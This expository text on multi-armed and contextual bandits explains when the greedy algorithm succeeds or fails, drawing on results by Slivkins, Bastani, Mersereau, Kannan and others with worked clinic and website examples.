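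In a *Lipschitz bandit*, the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose between 0 and 1 and knows that the mean rewards of two doses can't differ by more than the doses do. The best dose is 0.7, with a reward of 0.8, while a dose of 0.2 has a reward of 0.5. A decoy $f_{\text{dec}}$ can agree with the truth at 0.2 and fall as steeply as the structure allows on either side:

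$$f_{\text{dec}}(a') = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.5 - |a'-0.2|\bigr).$$

This function predicts a reward of 0 at the best dose. Results at 0.2 can't refute it, because they only restrict the reward at 0.7 to between 0 and 1. The doctor could get stuck this way on any suboptimal dose with a positive reward. Decoys therefore exist for almost every Lipschitz bandit.

Knowing the shape of the curve does not help if its position is unknown. Let the true reward be $0.8-(a-0.5)^2$. Moving the peak to 0.4 and lowering it to 0.79 gives a decoy, since the true reward at 0.4 is also 0.79. Another decoy peaks at 0.2 with a height of 0.71. Slivkins and colleagues use the same sideways shift to find decoys for almost all quadratic bandits and, under mild conditions on the curve, for almost all polynomial ones. The seller who fits demand lines has the same problem, with a decoy for almost every price.

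The losses from these decoys vary widely. A learner stuck at 0.4 loses 0.01 per round and one stuck at 0.2 loses 0.09, but regret is linear in both cases, so both count as failures under the theorem.

### When contexts remove the decoys

With contexts, the learner chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an arm to each context. A decoy must now predict the policy's reward correctly in every context, which is harder when there are many different contexts. The theorem carries over with this change. If there are $X$ contexts and the rarest has probability $p_0$, regret without a decoy is at most

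$$T_0 + \frac{(XK/\Gamma)^2}{p_0}\,O(\log t).$$

The factor $1/p_0$ allows for the possibility that only a rare context exposes a mistake.

In a *linear contextual bandit*, the context describes each arm by a list of $d$ numbers, and one list of $d$ unknown weights applies to all arms. Slivkins and colleagues prove that there are no decoys if each arm's possible descriptions span all $d$ dimensions and every combination of the arms' descriptions can occur. For any policy, the proof selects contexts one at a time. As long as the descriptions of the arms chosen so far do not span all $d$ dimensions, each arm has a possible description outside their span, and some context gives every arm such a description at once. Whichever arm the policy chooses in that context, its description adds a dimension to the span. After $d$ such contexts, only the true weights are consistent with the policy's mean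 rewards.

Very small differences between contexts are enough to remove a decoy. Suppose that each day, independently for each design, either the first or the second number in its description is 0.01 above its original value. The design (1, −1) then appears as (1.01, −1) or (1, −0.99) and earns 0.406 or 0.402 on average. The false weights (0.2, −0.2) predict 0.402 and 0.398, so they are no longer a decoy. But with noise of 1, the learner needs 62,500 results just to bring the standard error down to 0.004, the gap between the predicted and actual averages. This counts as a success under the theorem, although the learner may lose a lot before then.

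Varied contexts don't help if they provide no evidence about the weight that needs to be learned. Suppose a new treatment works equally well for everybody, and its effect depends on a weight that affects no other treatment. A doctor who wrongly thinks the new treatment is harmful never uses it, and results from other treatments provide no evidence about that weight, however varied the patients are. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a decoy exists in a class of problems like this.

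Almost every problem in Lipschitz contextual bandits has a decoy. From each observed reward, the learner can draw conclusions only about similar arms in similar contexts, so a false reward function can match the policy's rewards in every context and give low rewards to all the alternatives. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that the greedy algorithm seems to succeed only with both varied contexts and rewards determined by a few parameters.

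### Arms that share one unknown quantity

A greedy learner can also succeed without contexts if every arm provides information about all the others. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study arms whose mean rewards all depend on one unknown number $Z$. Arm $\ell$ has mean $\eta_\ell + u_\ell Z$, and the learner knows every $\eta_\ell$ and $u_\ell$. For example, similar advertisements might all do better or worse depending on customers' interest in the product.

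If no $u_\ell$ is zero, subtracting $\eta_\ell$ from a reward and dividing by $u_\ell$ gives $Z$ plus noise. The average of these measurements converges to $Z$ whichever arms the learner chooses, so exploration is unnecessary.

This also makes the greedy choice optimal once the learner is certain enough. Let Δ be the difference between the two highest estimated rewards, $s$ the standard deviation of the learner's belief about $Z$, and γ the discount factor. Choosing any other arm gives up at least Δ now. Even perfect knowledge of $Z$ would add at most $s\max_\ell|u_\ell|$ to each later reward on average. The greedy choice is therefore optimal whenever

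$$\Delta > \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; s\,\max_\ell |u_\ell|.$$

With probability one, this condition eventually holds permanently as $s$ shrinks. From then on, the greedy and optimal learners choose the same arm, and both settle on the best one.

The regret bounds do not depend on the number of arms. With two arms whose means are $Z$ and $-Z$, the greedy learner makes a mistake only if its estimate of $Z$ has the wrong sign. If $|Z| = \delta$, mistakes become rare after about $1/\delta^2$ rounds and each adds $2\delta$ to the regret, so total regret is of order $1/\delta$ however long the series lasts. The worst value of $Z$ for a series of $T$ rounds is about $1/\sqrt T$ from zero and gives regret of order $\sqrt T$.

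Such values are rare if the prior spreads its probability smoothly. In round $t$, a mistake is likely only if $Z$ is within about $1/\sqrt t$ of zero. This has probability of order $1/\sqrt t$, and the loss when it happens is also of order $1/\sqrt t$. The average loss in round $t$ is therefore of order $1/t$, and the total over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$. Mersereau and colleagues prove this bound for the greedy rule and show that no policy can guarantee slower growth for every problem of this kind.

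The result breaks down if even one arm has $u_\ell = 0$, because that arm's results contain no information about $Z$. Mersereau and colleagues call such an arm a "retirement option". The established treatment with a known cure rate is an example. Any false value of $Z$ that makes this arm look best is a decoy. If the noise is normal and the arm would be best for some value of $Z$, both the greedy learner and the optimal discounted learner can settle on it permanently when another arm is better.

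### Richer feedback and longer decisions

Extra feedback can remove decoys. Suppose the website's owner sees how much each feature contributed as well as the total reward. For the design (1, −1), the true contributions average 0.6 and −0.2, but the false weights predict 0.2 and 0.2. Both pairs add up to 0.4, so the owner needs the separate figures to see that the weights are wrong.

Slivkins and colleagues extend the theorem to any feedback that includes the reward. The learner picks the model that makes the observations so far most likely, rather than the one with the smallest squared error in rewards. A decoy must correctly predict the full distribution of rewards and other observations under the policy it recommends. The proof assumes a limit on how much more likely any observation can be under one model than under another, so an observation that is possible under one model must be possible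 under all of them. This excludes the example of the treatment that cures either everybody or nobody.

This framework includes *reinforcement learning* with separate episodes, in which each action can change the situation the learner faces next. *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) studies a version in which the long-run value of an action is a linear function of known features. Here a decoy is another possible environment in which the learner's policy is optimal but produces the same sequences of events, with the same probabilities, as in the true environment.

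They show that a decoy always involves a combination of features that the policy's own data never reveal but that affects how actions compare in situations the policy reaches. The controller who always chose $-0.5s$ had a similar problem, because the state and the action always moved together. Unseen features do no harm if they matter only for patients the clinic never treats. The greedy rule can therefore succeed even when the data don't vary in every direction. Saravanan and Salla suggest exploring only when the data don't determine the effect of a combination of features that could change a decision.

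They prove that when there are no decoys, the greedy learner has regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, under several further assumptions. One of these assumptions is that the class of environments contains a decoy wherever the geometry allows one. Their result on failure is weaker than the one for bandits because they don't prove that every decoy can trap the learner. They construct a problem with two steps and two actions in which the greedy learner loses at least half a unit of reward per episode.

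### How much credit the greedy rule deserves

Slivkins and colleagues argue that greedy learners succeed only where the problem is easy. They call an algorithm *information-aware* if it stops choosing an arm once the data establish, with high confidence, the arm's mean and that an arm with this mean can't be the best. Every such algorithm has sublinear regret in a self-identifiable problem. After about $\log t/\Gamma^2$ trials of a suboptimal arm, only one possible value of its mean fits the data, and an arm with that mean can't be the best, so the algorithm drops it. Even an algorithm that repeats one arm until the structure rules it out would succeed.

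The argument is correct about how regret grows, but it depends on which algorithms count as reasonable. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε isn't information-aware, and its regret grows linearly even in problems where the greedy rule succeeds.

A problem that is easy for the greedy rule can be hard for a more careful learner. Slivkins and colleagues consider a structure with two possible reward functions, (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). If (0.5, 1) is true, the greedy rule succeeds, because a learner who wrongly believes (2, 1) chooses the first arm and sees that its reward isn't 2. But the second arm, which is then the best, has a reward of 1 under both functions, so choosing it can't rule out (2, 1). A learner who wants to do well in both cases has to keep checking the first arm from time to time.

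If (2, 1) is true instead, the careful learner has an easier task because results from the first arm confirm that it is the best. The greedy learner can fail permanently here, since an unlucky start may lead it to the second arm, whose average reward is exactly what (0.5, 1) predicts. The greedy rule accepts this risk to avoid checking the first arm when (0.5, 1) is true.

### What the theorem leaves open

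The full theorem requires finitely many functions, so Slivkins and colleagues round the weights, rewards or curves in their examples. All functions must share the same set of rounded rewards. Otherwise, rounding alone could eliminate a decoy, for example by changing its mean reward for an arm from 0.5 to 0.4 while the true mean stayed at 0.5.

A partial version of the test, with a margin ε, holds for infinite structures with finitely many arms. The greedy rule has logarithmic regret if every suboptimal arm remains suboptimal under all functions in the structure that put that arm's mean within ε of its true value. The rule fails with positive probability if the structure contains a decoy and every reward function within distance ε of it. In that case, the learner's preferred function may keep changing forever while the chosen arm stays the same. Some problems meet neither condition.

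The failure condition excludes some linear structures, although Slivkins and colleagues expect it to cover most continuous structures, including linear ones. The website has four designs and only two weights, so almost any small change to the four mean rewards produces a function that isn't linear. As a result, no linear function there meets the condition. The direct calculation shows that the learner can still get stuck, so failure is more common than this version of the theorem can establish.

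The constants are also a problem. The greedy rule is exactly optimal for Feldman's doctor, but $(K/\Gamma)^2\ln t$ is 921 after 10,000 patients, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. Always giving the worse treatment would lose only 2,000 cures. If the cure rates were 50 and 48 percent, the greedy rule would still be exactly optimal, but the expression would be about 92,000, far more than the number of patients.

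A positive probability of failure can be too small to matter. If the chance of getting stuck were one in a million and the loss 0.4 per round, the expected loss over 10,000 rounds would be 0.004. Zhou and colleagues separate this part of regret, which grows with time, from the temporary regret of finding out which arms are worse. They argue that over a fixed period, a small risk of getting stuck can add less regret than the exploration needed to eliminate it.

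More warm-up data reduce the website's risk but don't eliminate it, as with two unrelated treatments, because normally distributed noise can make any finite set of results resemble the decoy's predictions. With 100 results per design, though, this would require the estimated sum of the weights to be wrong by more than five standard errors.

Slivkins and colleagues note that guarantees with better constants exist for only a few structures. These guarantees cover the greedy algorithm's failure on unrelated arms and its success on linear contextual bandits whose contexts vary enough.

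## Varied contexts as a substitute for exploration

If patients differ enough, each treatment looks best for some of them, so a doctor who always gives the treatment that looks best for the current patient keeps using and learning about every treatment. Bastani and colleagues proved that, with two treatments, this greedy rule achieves the best possible growth rate of regret under a strong assumption about how patients vary. The assumption fails if the doctor also has to learn how well each treatment works on average.

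### A clinic where neither treatment can drop out

In the earlier clinic example, half the patients are young, A cures 70 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old, and B cures half of each group. Suppose the doctor already knows that each treatment cures half of all patients, but not which age group does better on which treatment. Let $x$ be +1 for a young patient and −1 for an old one. Treatment $i$ then has a cure rate of $0.5+\beta_i x$, and the doctor only has to learn $\beta_i$ for each treatment. The true values are 0.2 for A and 0 for B.

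The greedy doctor gives young patients the treatment with the higher estimate of $\beta$ and old patients the one with the lower estimate. As long as the estimates differ, each treatment goes to one age group, or half of all patients. Suppose unlucky early results give A an estimate of −0.3 and B an estimate of 0. The doctor gives A to the old, expecting to cure 80 percent of them, but only 30 percent recover. A's estimate rises towards 0.2, and once it passes B's, the doctor swaps the groups. The doctor can't stop using A altogether, because any result that lowers its predicted cure rate for the young raises the predicted rate for the old.

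The doctor learns quickly here. After 100 patients, the estimated difference between the two values has a standard error of about 0.1, so the chance that the doctor still has the groups the wrong way round is about 2 percent. Adding up these chances over all patients, however many there are, gives a total expected loss of two or three cures.

### Covariate diversity and the margin condition

In the general model, the context $X$ is a list of $d$ numbers and treatment $i$ has a mean reward of $X^\top\beta_i$. Contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and none is longer than $x_{\max}$. *Covariate diversity* holds if there is a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that, for every direction $u$,

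$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[XX^\top\,\mathbb 1\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\bigr]\Bigr)\ \ge\ \lambda_0 .$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ keeps only the contexts on one side of a cut through the origin. The matrix measures their spread from the origin in each direction, and its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is the smallest such spread. The condition requires a spread of at least $\lambda_0$ in every direction, for every cut. In the clinic, every cut leaves one age group on each side. Each group is half the patients and $x^2$ is 1 for everybody, so $\lambda_0$ is 1/2.

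Cuts through the origin matter because a greedy doctor choosing between two treatments divides patients along one. The first treatment looks better exactly when $X^\top(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)$ is positive, where hats mark estimates. Those estimates may be badly wrong, so the condition has to hold for every such cut.

Symmetry gives an easier test. The matrix $XX^\top$ is the same for a context and its exact opposite, and any cut leaves at least one of the two on each side. If opposite contexts are equally likely, each side therefore keeps at least half of the total spread. Independent yes-or-no measurements, coded as ±1 with equal probability, give $\lambda_0=1/2$ however many there are. Bastani and colleagues show that opposite contexts need only have comparable probabilities, and only within some set that spreads in every direction. A uniform distribution over a region around the origin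 and a truncated normal distribution centred there both qualify.

The second assumption, the *margin condition*, limits how many patients are close calls. For some constant $C_0$ and every $\kappa>0$,

$$\mathbb P\bigl[\,0<|X^\top(\beta_i-\beta_j)|\le\kappa\,\bigr]\ \le\ C_0\,\kappa .$$

The limit on the share of patients for whom two treatments differ by less than $\kappa$ thus halves when $\kappa$ halves. In the clinic, the treatments differ by 0.2 for every patient, so $C_0=5$ works. The greedy rule also learns without this condition, but its regret can grow faster.

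### The proof for two treatments

The proof first shows that each treatment gets at least a constant share of patients. Every context has squared length at most $x_{\max}^2$, so the spread on one side of a cut is at most $x_{\max}^2$ times the probability that a context falls on that side. Covariate diversity requires this spread to be at least $\lambda_0$, so the probability is at least $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$.

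Even with a steady supply of patients, the doctor could learn only the sum of two tests' weights if each patient on a treatment had equal scores on those tests. For each treatment, the proof therefore adds up $XX^\top$ over the patients who got it and tracks the smallest eigenvalue of the total, which measures how much the doctor knows about the least-known combination of weights. Whatever happened earlier, each new patient adds at least $\lambda_0/2$ to this eigenvalue on average. (The factor of one half allows for ties, which the doctor breaks by flipping a coin.) After $t$ patients, the eigenvalue exceeds $\lambda_0 t/4$, except with probability at most $d\,e^{-\lambda_0t/(40x_{\max}^2)}$.

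The error in the least-squares estimates is at most the accumulated noise divided by this eigenvalue. Positive and negative noise mostly cancel, so the accumulated noise grows only like $\sqrt t$ while the eigenvalue grows like $t$, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. Textbook results on least squares don't apply directly, because earlier outcomes influence which patients get which treatment. But the doctor chooses before seeing the patient's outcome, so the noise still has mean zero given the choice, and Bastani and colleagues use a version of the argument that assumes only this.

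Once the predictions are accurate to about $1/\sqrt t$, the doctor makes mistakes only on patients for whom the treatments differ by less than that. The margin condition limits these patients to a share of order $1/\sqrt t$, and each of them loses at most about $1/\sqrt t$. The expected loss on patient $t$ is therefore of order $1/t$, and the total over $T$ patients is of order $\log T$. Without the margin condition, the treatments could differ by this little for nearly every patient, and the total loss could reach order $\sqrt T$.

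The leading term of the bound is a universal constant times

$$\frac{C_0\,\sigma^2x_{\max}^4\,d(\log d)^{3/2}}{\lambda_0^2}\,\log T$$

for large $d$, where σ measures the noise. Halving the diversity constant quadruples it. The universal constant is large. For the clinic, the full expression comes to roughly 100,000 lost cures over 10,000 patients, although a doctor who always chose wrongly would lose only 2,000. The theorem establishes the growth rate and gives no useful estimate of the loss itself.

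### Why no other method has a better rate

Goldenshluger and Zeevi studied the same problem in 2013 and wrote that they could not prove the greedy rule reaches the best rate. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\log T$ with two arms. The contexts in their proof satisfy covariate diversity, so their lower bound also applies to the problems in the theorem, and the greedy rule's regret matches that bound.

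Exploring couldn't improve the rate because the greedy doctor already gives each treatment a constant share of varied patients. Even a doctor who saw how every patient would have done on both treatments would have estimation errors of order $1/\sqrt t$, and would choose wrongly for some patients for whom the treatments are almost equally good. More data could reduce the constant but not the rate. The clinic's loss stops growing only because the clinic has no such patients.

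Bastani and colleagues extend the theorem to logistic regression and similar models, in which the chance of a cure increases with $X^\top\beta_i$.

### What an intercept changes

The doctor in the clinic knew in advance that both treatments cure half of all patients. More often, a doctor wants to find out the average cure rate. Each treatment then needs an extra weight, an *intercept*, and the context becomes $(1,x)$. For the cut with $u=(-1,0)$, the product $X^\top u$ is −1 for every patient, so no patients are on the side where $X^\top u \ge 0$ and the diversity constant is zero. This happens whatever else the context contains.

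If a treatment's estimated intercept is low enough, the treatment looks worse for every patient and the greedy doctor stops using it. Suppose early results suggest that A cures 30 percent of the young and 10 percent of the old, while B cures half of each. The doctor then gives everybody B, which loses 1,000 cures over 10,000 patients. With two weights and two age groups, results from the young also provide no evidence about the old, so the clinic is in effect two clinics, each exposed to the two-arm trap. If the doctor starts with one patient of each age on each treatment, there is a 15 percent chance that A fails on its young patient and B cures its own, after which no young patient ever gets A.

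Centring the measurements, so that an average patient has a context of zero, doesn't solve the problem. Without an intercept, the model implies that this average patient does equally well on every treatment. Combined with covariate diversity, the model also implies that each of the two treatments is at least as good as the other for at least a fraction $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of patients. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simplest medical case, in which one treatment cures 50 percent of patients and the other 30 percent, regardless of their measurements.

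Acting greedily can still work when there is an unknown constant to learn. The doctor in Woodroofe's one-armed bandit also had to learn one, but knew how the new treatment's advantage rose with the test result. There were always some patients whose results were high enough to favour the new treatment, so a greedy doctor would keep using it and learning about it.

Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems with two arms and three covariates, each for 10,000 rounds. When contexts came from a truncated normal distribution around zero, the greedy rule had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a method with scheduled exploration. When they added an intercept, the greedy rule's average regret grew linearly.

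A fairness requirement can help with intercepts. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, consider two arms with intercepts and require that similar people have similar chances of getting each arm. If $p(x)$ is the probability of choosing the first arm in context $x$, then $|p(x)-p(x')|$ may not exceed $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The greedy rule violates this because $p(x)$ jumps from 0 to 1 where the arms look equally good.

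Suppose test results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first treatment's advantage is $x-0.5$, and $L$ is 5. The best fair policy raises $p$ steadily from 0 at a result of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. A fifth of the patients get a treatment partly by chance, at an average loss of 1/600 per patient. Xue and colleagues assign every patient by coin toss in an opening phase and then follow whichever fair policy looks best. They prove that both arms keep receiving varied contexts, so no further forced exploration is needed.

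The opening phase is probably much of the reason the method works. It places the estimated boundary inside the range of actual patients, so even the plain greedy rule would then assign a varied group to each treatment. Xue and colleagues also assume that the true boundary lies well inside that range, so neither treatment is better for everyone. The best fair policy depends on how patients are distributed along the boundary, and the learner has to learn that distribution too. Regret against that policy grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ with up to three covariates, but as $T^{2/3}$ with four.

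### Three or more treatments

Covariate diversity doesn't protect the greedy rule when there are more than two treatments. An example is the earlier clinic without an intercept, where the constant is 1/2, with a third treatment added.

| Treatment | True $\beta$ | Cures among the young | Cures among the old | Estimate after a bad start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
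| B | 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | 40% | 60% | −0.1 |

The doctor gives B to the young and C to the old, because they have the highest and lowest estimates. The results of both treatments match the predictions on average. A has the middle estimate, so it looks second best for every patient and the doctor may never use it again, although it is the best treatment for the young. Never using A again would mean 500 fewer cures over 10,000 patients.

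The same thing can happen with more covariates. If a treatment's estimated weights are a weighted average of other treatments' estimates, its predicted reward is the same average of theirs, so it never exceeds the highest of them. With one covariate, this is true of the middle one of any three treatments. With $d$ covariates, it requires at least $d+2$ treatments, except by coincidence. Even with fewer, a treatment may look best for very few patients. This may explain why, in simulations by Bastani and colleagues, the greedy rule did much better with more covariates and worse with more treatments.

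Bastani and colleagues showed that the Gibbs distributions, a broad family of distributions over ±1 measurements, provide enough diversity for two arms. Kim and Oh (2024) prove in *Local Anti-Concentration Class* that this result does not extend to three or more arms.

### Success with some probability

The greedy rule can fail in these cases, but it doesn't always. Bastani and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows intercepts and any number $K$ of arms. It assumes that each arm either beats all the others by more than some margin $h$ for a varied group of patients, or falls short of the best arm by more than $h$ for every patient. The doctor begins by giving each treatment to $m$ randomly chosen patients.

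The proof derives the probability that every estimate stays within $h/(2x_{\max})$ of the truth from then on. Each prediction is then off by at most $h/2$, so a treatment that beats the others by more than $h$ for some group still looks best for that group. Those patients keep receiving it, and their results keep its estimate accurate. A treatment that is worse by more than $h$ for every group never looks best.

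In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees logarithmic regret with probability at least

$$1-\frac{3Kd\,e^{-D K_{\text{opt}}m}}{1-e^{-D}},\qquad D=\min\Bigl\{\frac{0.153\,\lambda_1}{x_{\max}^2},\ \frac{\lambda_1^2h^2}{32\,d\,\sigma^2x_{\max}^4}\Bigr\}.$$

Here $K_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of arms that are best for at least one patient, and $\lambda_1$ is the smallest spread of contexts within any group of patients who share a best arm. In the full version of the theorem, the guaranteed probability rises with more warm-up data, less noise, fewer arms, larger or more varied groups, and clearer differences between arms. With no noise, the greedy rule succeeds whenever the warm-up patients on each treatment vary enough for least squares to determine that treatment's weights.

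The simple formula greatly understates the chance of success. Bastani and colleagues give an example with three arms and two covariates in which $h$ is 0.3 and $\lambda_1$ is about 0.025. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a probability above zero only after about 46,000 warm-up observations per arm. Their full expression also works with very small warm-ups, but they call even that very conservative.

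Even a small chance of failure makes expected regret linear. A doctor treating a single series of patients may accept that risk, but a hospital chain that runs thousands of such series will see some of them fail.

### One set of weights for all arms

When each arm has its own description and one list of weights $\theta$ applies to all arms, every result helps to estimate $\theta$, so never choosing a particular arm is not a problem in itself. But a greedy learner picks descriptions that score highly on its current estimate, so the chosen descriptions can vary much less than those on offer and may be too alike to estimate $\theta$ well.

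Kim and Oh deal with this by limiting how steeply the probability density of the contexts can change. Let $f$ be the joint density of all the arms' descriptions in a round. Their *local anti-concentration* condition is

$$\|\nabla\log f(x)\|_\infty\ \le\ \mathcal L(\|x\|_\infty),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is a polynomial that never decreases and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in a list. If $\mathcal L$ were 2 everywhere, changing one number in a description by 0.1 could raise the density by at most 22 percent. The density therefore can't pile up sharply around a point. Normal, exponential, uniform, Laplace and Student's $t$ distributions all qualify.

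The condition suits greedy learning because it still holds within the rounds in which the learner picks a given arm. Restricting attention to those rounds divides the density of their contexts by a constant, which leaves the slope of its logarithm unchanged. The contexts seen with that arm therefore come from a density as smooth as the original, so they still vary in every direction.

Kim and Oh prove that regret then grows no faster than a power of $\log T$, for any number of arms. They don't assume a margin condition, because the smooth density limits how often the best arms are nearly tied. Earlier work on this model, including that of Kannan and colleagues, covered Gaussian contexts and guaranteed only regret of order $\sqrt T$, or $T^{1/3}$ on average over a prior. The contexts must be independent from round to round, but their distribution may change, and descriptions within a round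 may be correlated. The estimate of $\theta$ also converges in every direction at the rate $1/\sqrt t$, which UCB and Thompson sampling don't generally guarantee.

In their simulations, with 20 numbers per description, 20 or 100 arms and 1,000 rounds, the greedy rule had much lower regret than UCB or Thompson sampling. The contexts came from distributions like those in the theorem, which favoured the greedy rule. The theorem's condition requires a density, which excludes yes-or-no features and options whose descriptions never change.

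### Populations that vary only in part

Real contexts are rarely symmetric around zero or smooth in every direction. *New Classes of the Greedy-Applicable Arm Feature Distributions* (Ichikawa, Ito and colleagues, 2024) widens the range of contexts in which greedy methods can be used for *sparse* bandits, where descriptions are long but only a few weights differ from zero. Some methods need to know in advance how many weights are nonzero. Those that don't are greedy, so they rely on varied contexts. The paper adds several families of discrete, radial and mixed normal distributions, including some that are not symmetric around zero.

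They also prove that a mixed population provides enough variety if one part of it does. Under covariate diversity, every context adds a non-negative amount to the spread, so patients from a uniform group can't cancel the contribution of a varied one. If a tenth of all patients come from a group with a constant of $\lambda_0$, the whole population has a constant of at least $\lambda_0/10$. The guarantee is weaker, because the two-arm regret bound contains $1/\lambda_0^2$ and becomes 100 times as large. Ichikawa and colleagues likewise find that the regret bound tightens as the varied component's share grows.

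Covariate diversity also fails when some numbers in the context are always linear combinations of the others. A patient's record might list upper blood pressure, lower blood pressure and the difference between the two. The third number adds no information, so least squares can't separate the three weights and $\lambda_0$ is zero. This failure is harmless for a greedy doctor, because predictions for future patients don't require separating the weights. Dropping one of the three numbers restores the condition if the other two vary enough. The problem is more serious when such a relation holds for most contexts but not all, because only the rare exceptions provide evidence about one combination of weights.

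Li and colleagues point out that the positive results on varied contexts assume linear rewards and a stable environment, and that it is hard in practice to check whether contexts vary enough. The spread of all patients is easy to measure, but the theorems require spread among the patients who get each treatment, and the estimates determine who gets which treatment. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm monitors the spread within each treatment group as data arrive and switches to deliberate exploration if it grows too slowly.

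## Small random perturbations of the contexts

Covariate diversity requires contexts that differ a lot, but many decision-makers see cases that are nearly all alike. A doctor's patients may have much the same age and blood pressure, and a website may show every visitor the same few designs. The small differences that remain can eventually correct a greedy learner's wrong estimates if all arms share one set of weights, but they may not if each arm has its own.

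The theory comes from research on the running times of algorithms. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimization under linear constraints, takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed problems, yet it is fast in practice. As *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) recounts, Spielman and Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* in 2004 to explain this difference. They let an adversary choose any problem, then added a little random noise to its numbers. This made the expected running time polynomial, because the slow problems depend on exact relationships between their numbers, which the noise disrupts.

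### The perturbed adversary

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, ask whether the greedy rule's bad cases are equally fragile. In each round, an adversary who knows all earlier choices and results picks a description $\mu_i$ of length at most 1 for each arm $i$. Chance then adds independent normal noise to every number in it:

$$x_i=\mu_i+e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

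The learner sees $x_i$ and the reward depends on it, so the noise changes the context itself. If σ were zero, the adversary could offer the same arms in every round, which is an ordinary bandit problem.

Covariate diversity doesn't cover this model. If the adversary always sets one number in the context to 1 and σ is 0.1, the chance that this number is negative after the perturbation is about $10^{-23}$, so almost no contexts fall on one side of that cut. Kannan and colleagues therefore need weaker conditions than those of Bastani and colleagues.

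### One set of weights for all arms

Small differences between contexts remove the decoy on the website with two design features, but the learner may recover slowly. While it is stuck on the design (1, −1), it estimates the weights as (0.2, −0.2) instead of the true (0.6, 0.2), so it estimates their sum as 0 instead of 0.8.

If every number now varies with σ = 0.1, one visitor might see (1.08, −0.95) and another (0.97, −1.12). The false weights predict a mean reward of 0.406 for the first visitor, but the true mean is 0.458. Results from the wrong design therefore give some evidence about the sum of the weights. If the estimate of 0 for this sum rests on two warm-up observations, average results raise it to 0.4 after about 400 rounds, and the best design then starts to look better. With σ = 0.01 this takes about 40,000 rounds. At a loss of 0.4 per round, the total loss is about 160 with σ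 = 0.1 and 16,000 with σ = 0.01.

Kannan and colleagues prove that this kind of correction always happens when all arms share $d$ weights. With high probability, greedy regret is at most of order $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, up to logarithmic factors, even without warm-up data.

The difficulty in the proof is again that the chosen descriptions vary less than those on offer. The winning arm is often one whose noise happened to point in the direction of the estimated weights $\hat\beta$, so its noise varies less in that direction. The *diversity condition* requires that enough variation remains:

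$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[xx^\top \,\big|\, \hat\beta^\top e\ge b\bigr]\Bigr)\ \ge\ \lambda_0\qquad\text{whenever } b\le r\,\|\hat\beta\|.$$

Here $b$ is how much help the arm needs from the noise to win, and $r$ is the largest $b$ the condition has to cover. If two arms look equally good, the winner's noise in the direction of $\hat\beta$ keeps 68 percent of its variance. If an arm wins only when its noise in that direction exceeds 4.3 standard deviations, the noise keeps roughly 4 percent of its variance when the arm wins. Over 10,000 rounds, arms that need more than that win too rarely to matter. In every other direction the noise keeps essentially all its variance, so normal noise satisfies the condition with $\lambda_0$ of order $\sigma^2/\log T$.

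The rest of the proof resembles the one for two treatments. The estimation error after $t$ rounds is of order $\sqrt d/(\lambda_0\sqrt t)$, and summing it over $T$ rounds gives the bound. The bound grows like $\sqrt T$ rather than $\log T$ because the proof assumes no limit on how often near-ties occur.

### How little noise is too little

Since descriptions and weights have length at most 1, each round adds at most about 2 to the regret, so a regret bound above $2T$ is vacuous. The table compares the two figures for four weights, leaving out constants and logarithms.

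| Rounds | Largest possible regret | Bound with σ = 0.1 | Bound with σ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 200,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000,000 |

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the bound is vacuous until $T$ exceeds $d/(4\sigma^4)$. Cutting the noise to a tenth makes the bound 100 times as large, and it takes 10,000 times as many rounds to become informative. For a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability, the logarithmic factor multiplies the bound by about 50 at 10,000 rounds. With this factor included, the bound first becomes informative after about 120 million rounds for $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 4 trillion for $\sigma = 0.01$.

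The website learner recovered far sooner, which means that much of this delay comes from the proof. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (Sivakumar, Wu and Banerjee, 2020) improves the bound to order $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma$. With this bound, noise of 0.01 gives the figures that the table shows for 0.1. The algorithm makes arbitrary choices for a short initial phase, of order $d$ rounds up to logarithmic factors, before it acts greedily.

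### Separate weights for each arm

Noise helps much less when each arm has its own weights, because results from one arm give no information about another arm's weights. One can write this problem as one with shared weights by joining every arm's weights into a single long list and filling each arm's description with zeros wherever another arm's weights apply. But the noise never reaches those zeros, so the long descriptions don't vary in every direction.

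Kannan and colleagues give a simple example of failure. Arms A and B are each described by one number, and each has a single weight equal to 1. If the warm-up has $n$ observations of each arm, the adversary always sets the number to 1 for A and $1-1/\sqrt n$ for B. With 100 observations, B's number is 0.9, so A is better by about 0.1. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each arm's predicted reward has a standard error of 0.1 after the warm-up, and B looks better about 24 percent of the time. The learner can then get stuck on B, as in the two-arm trap. With σ just under 0.005, the perturbations change each prediction too little to make the learner try A again unless the predictions are nearly tied.

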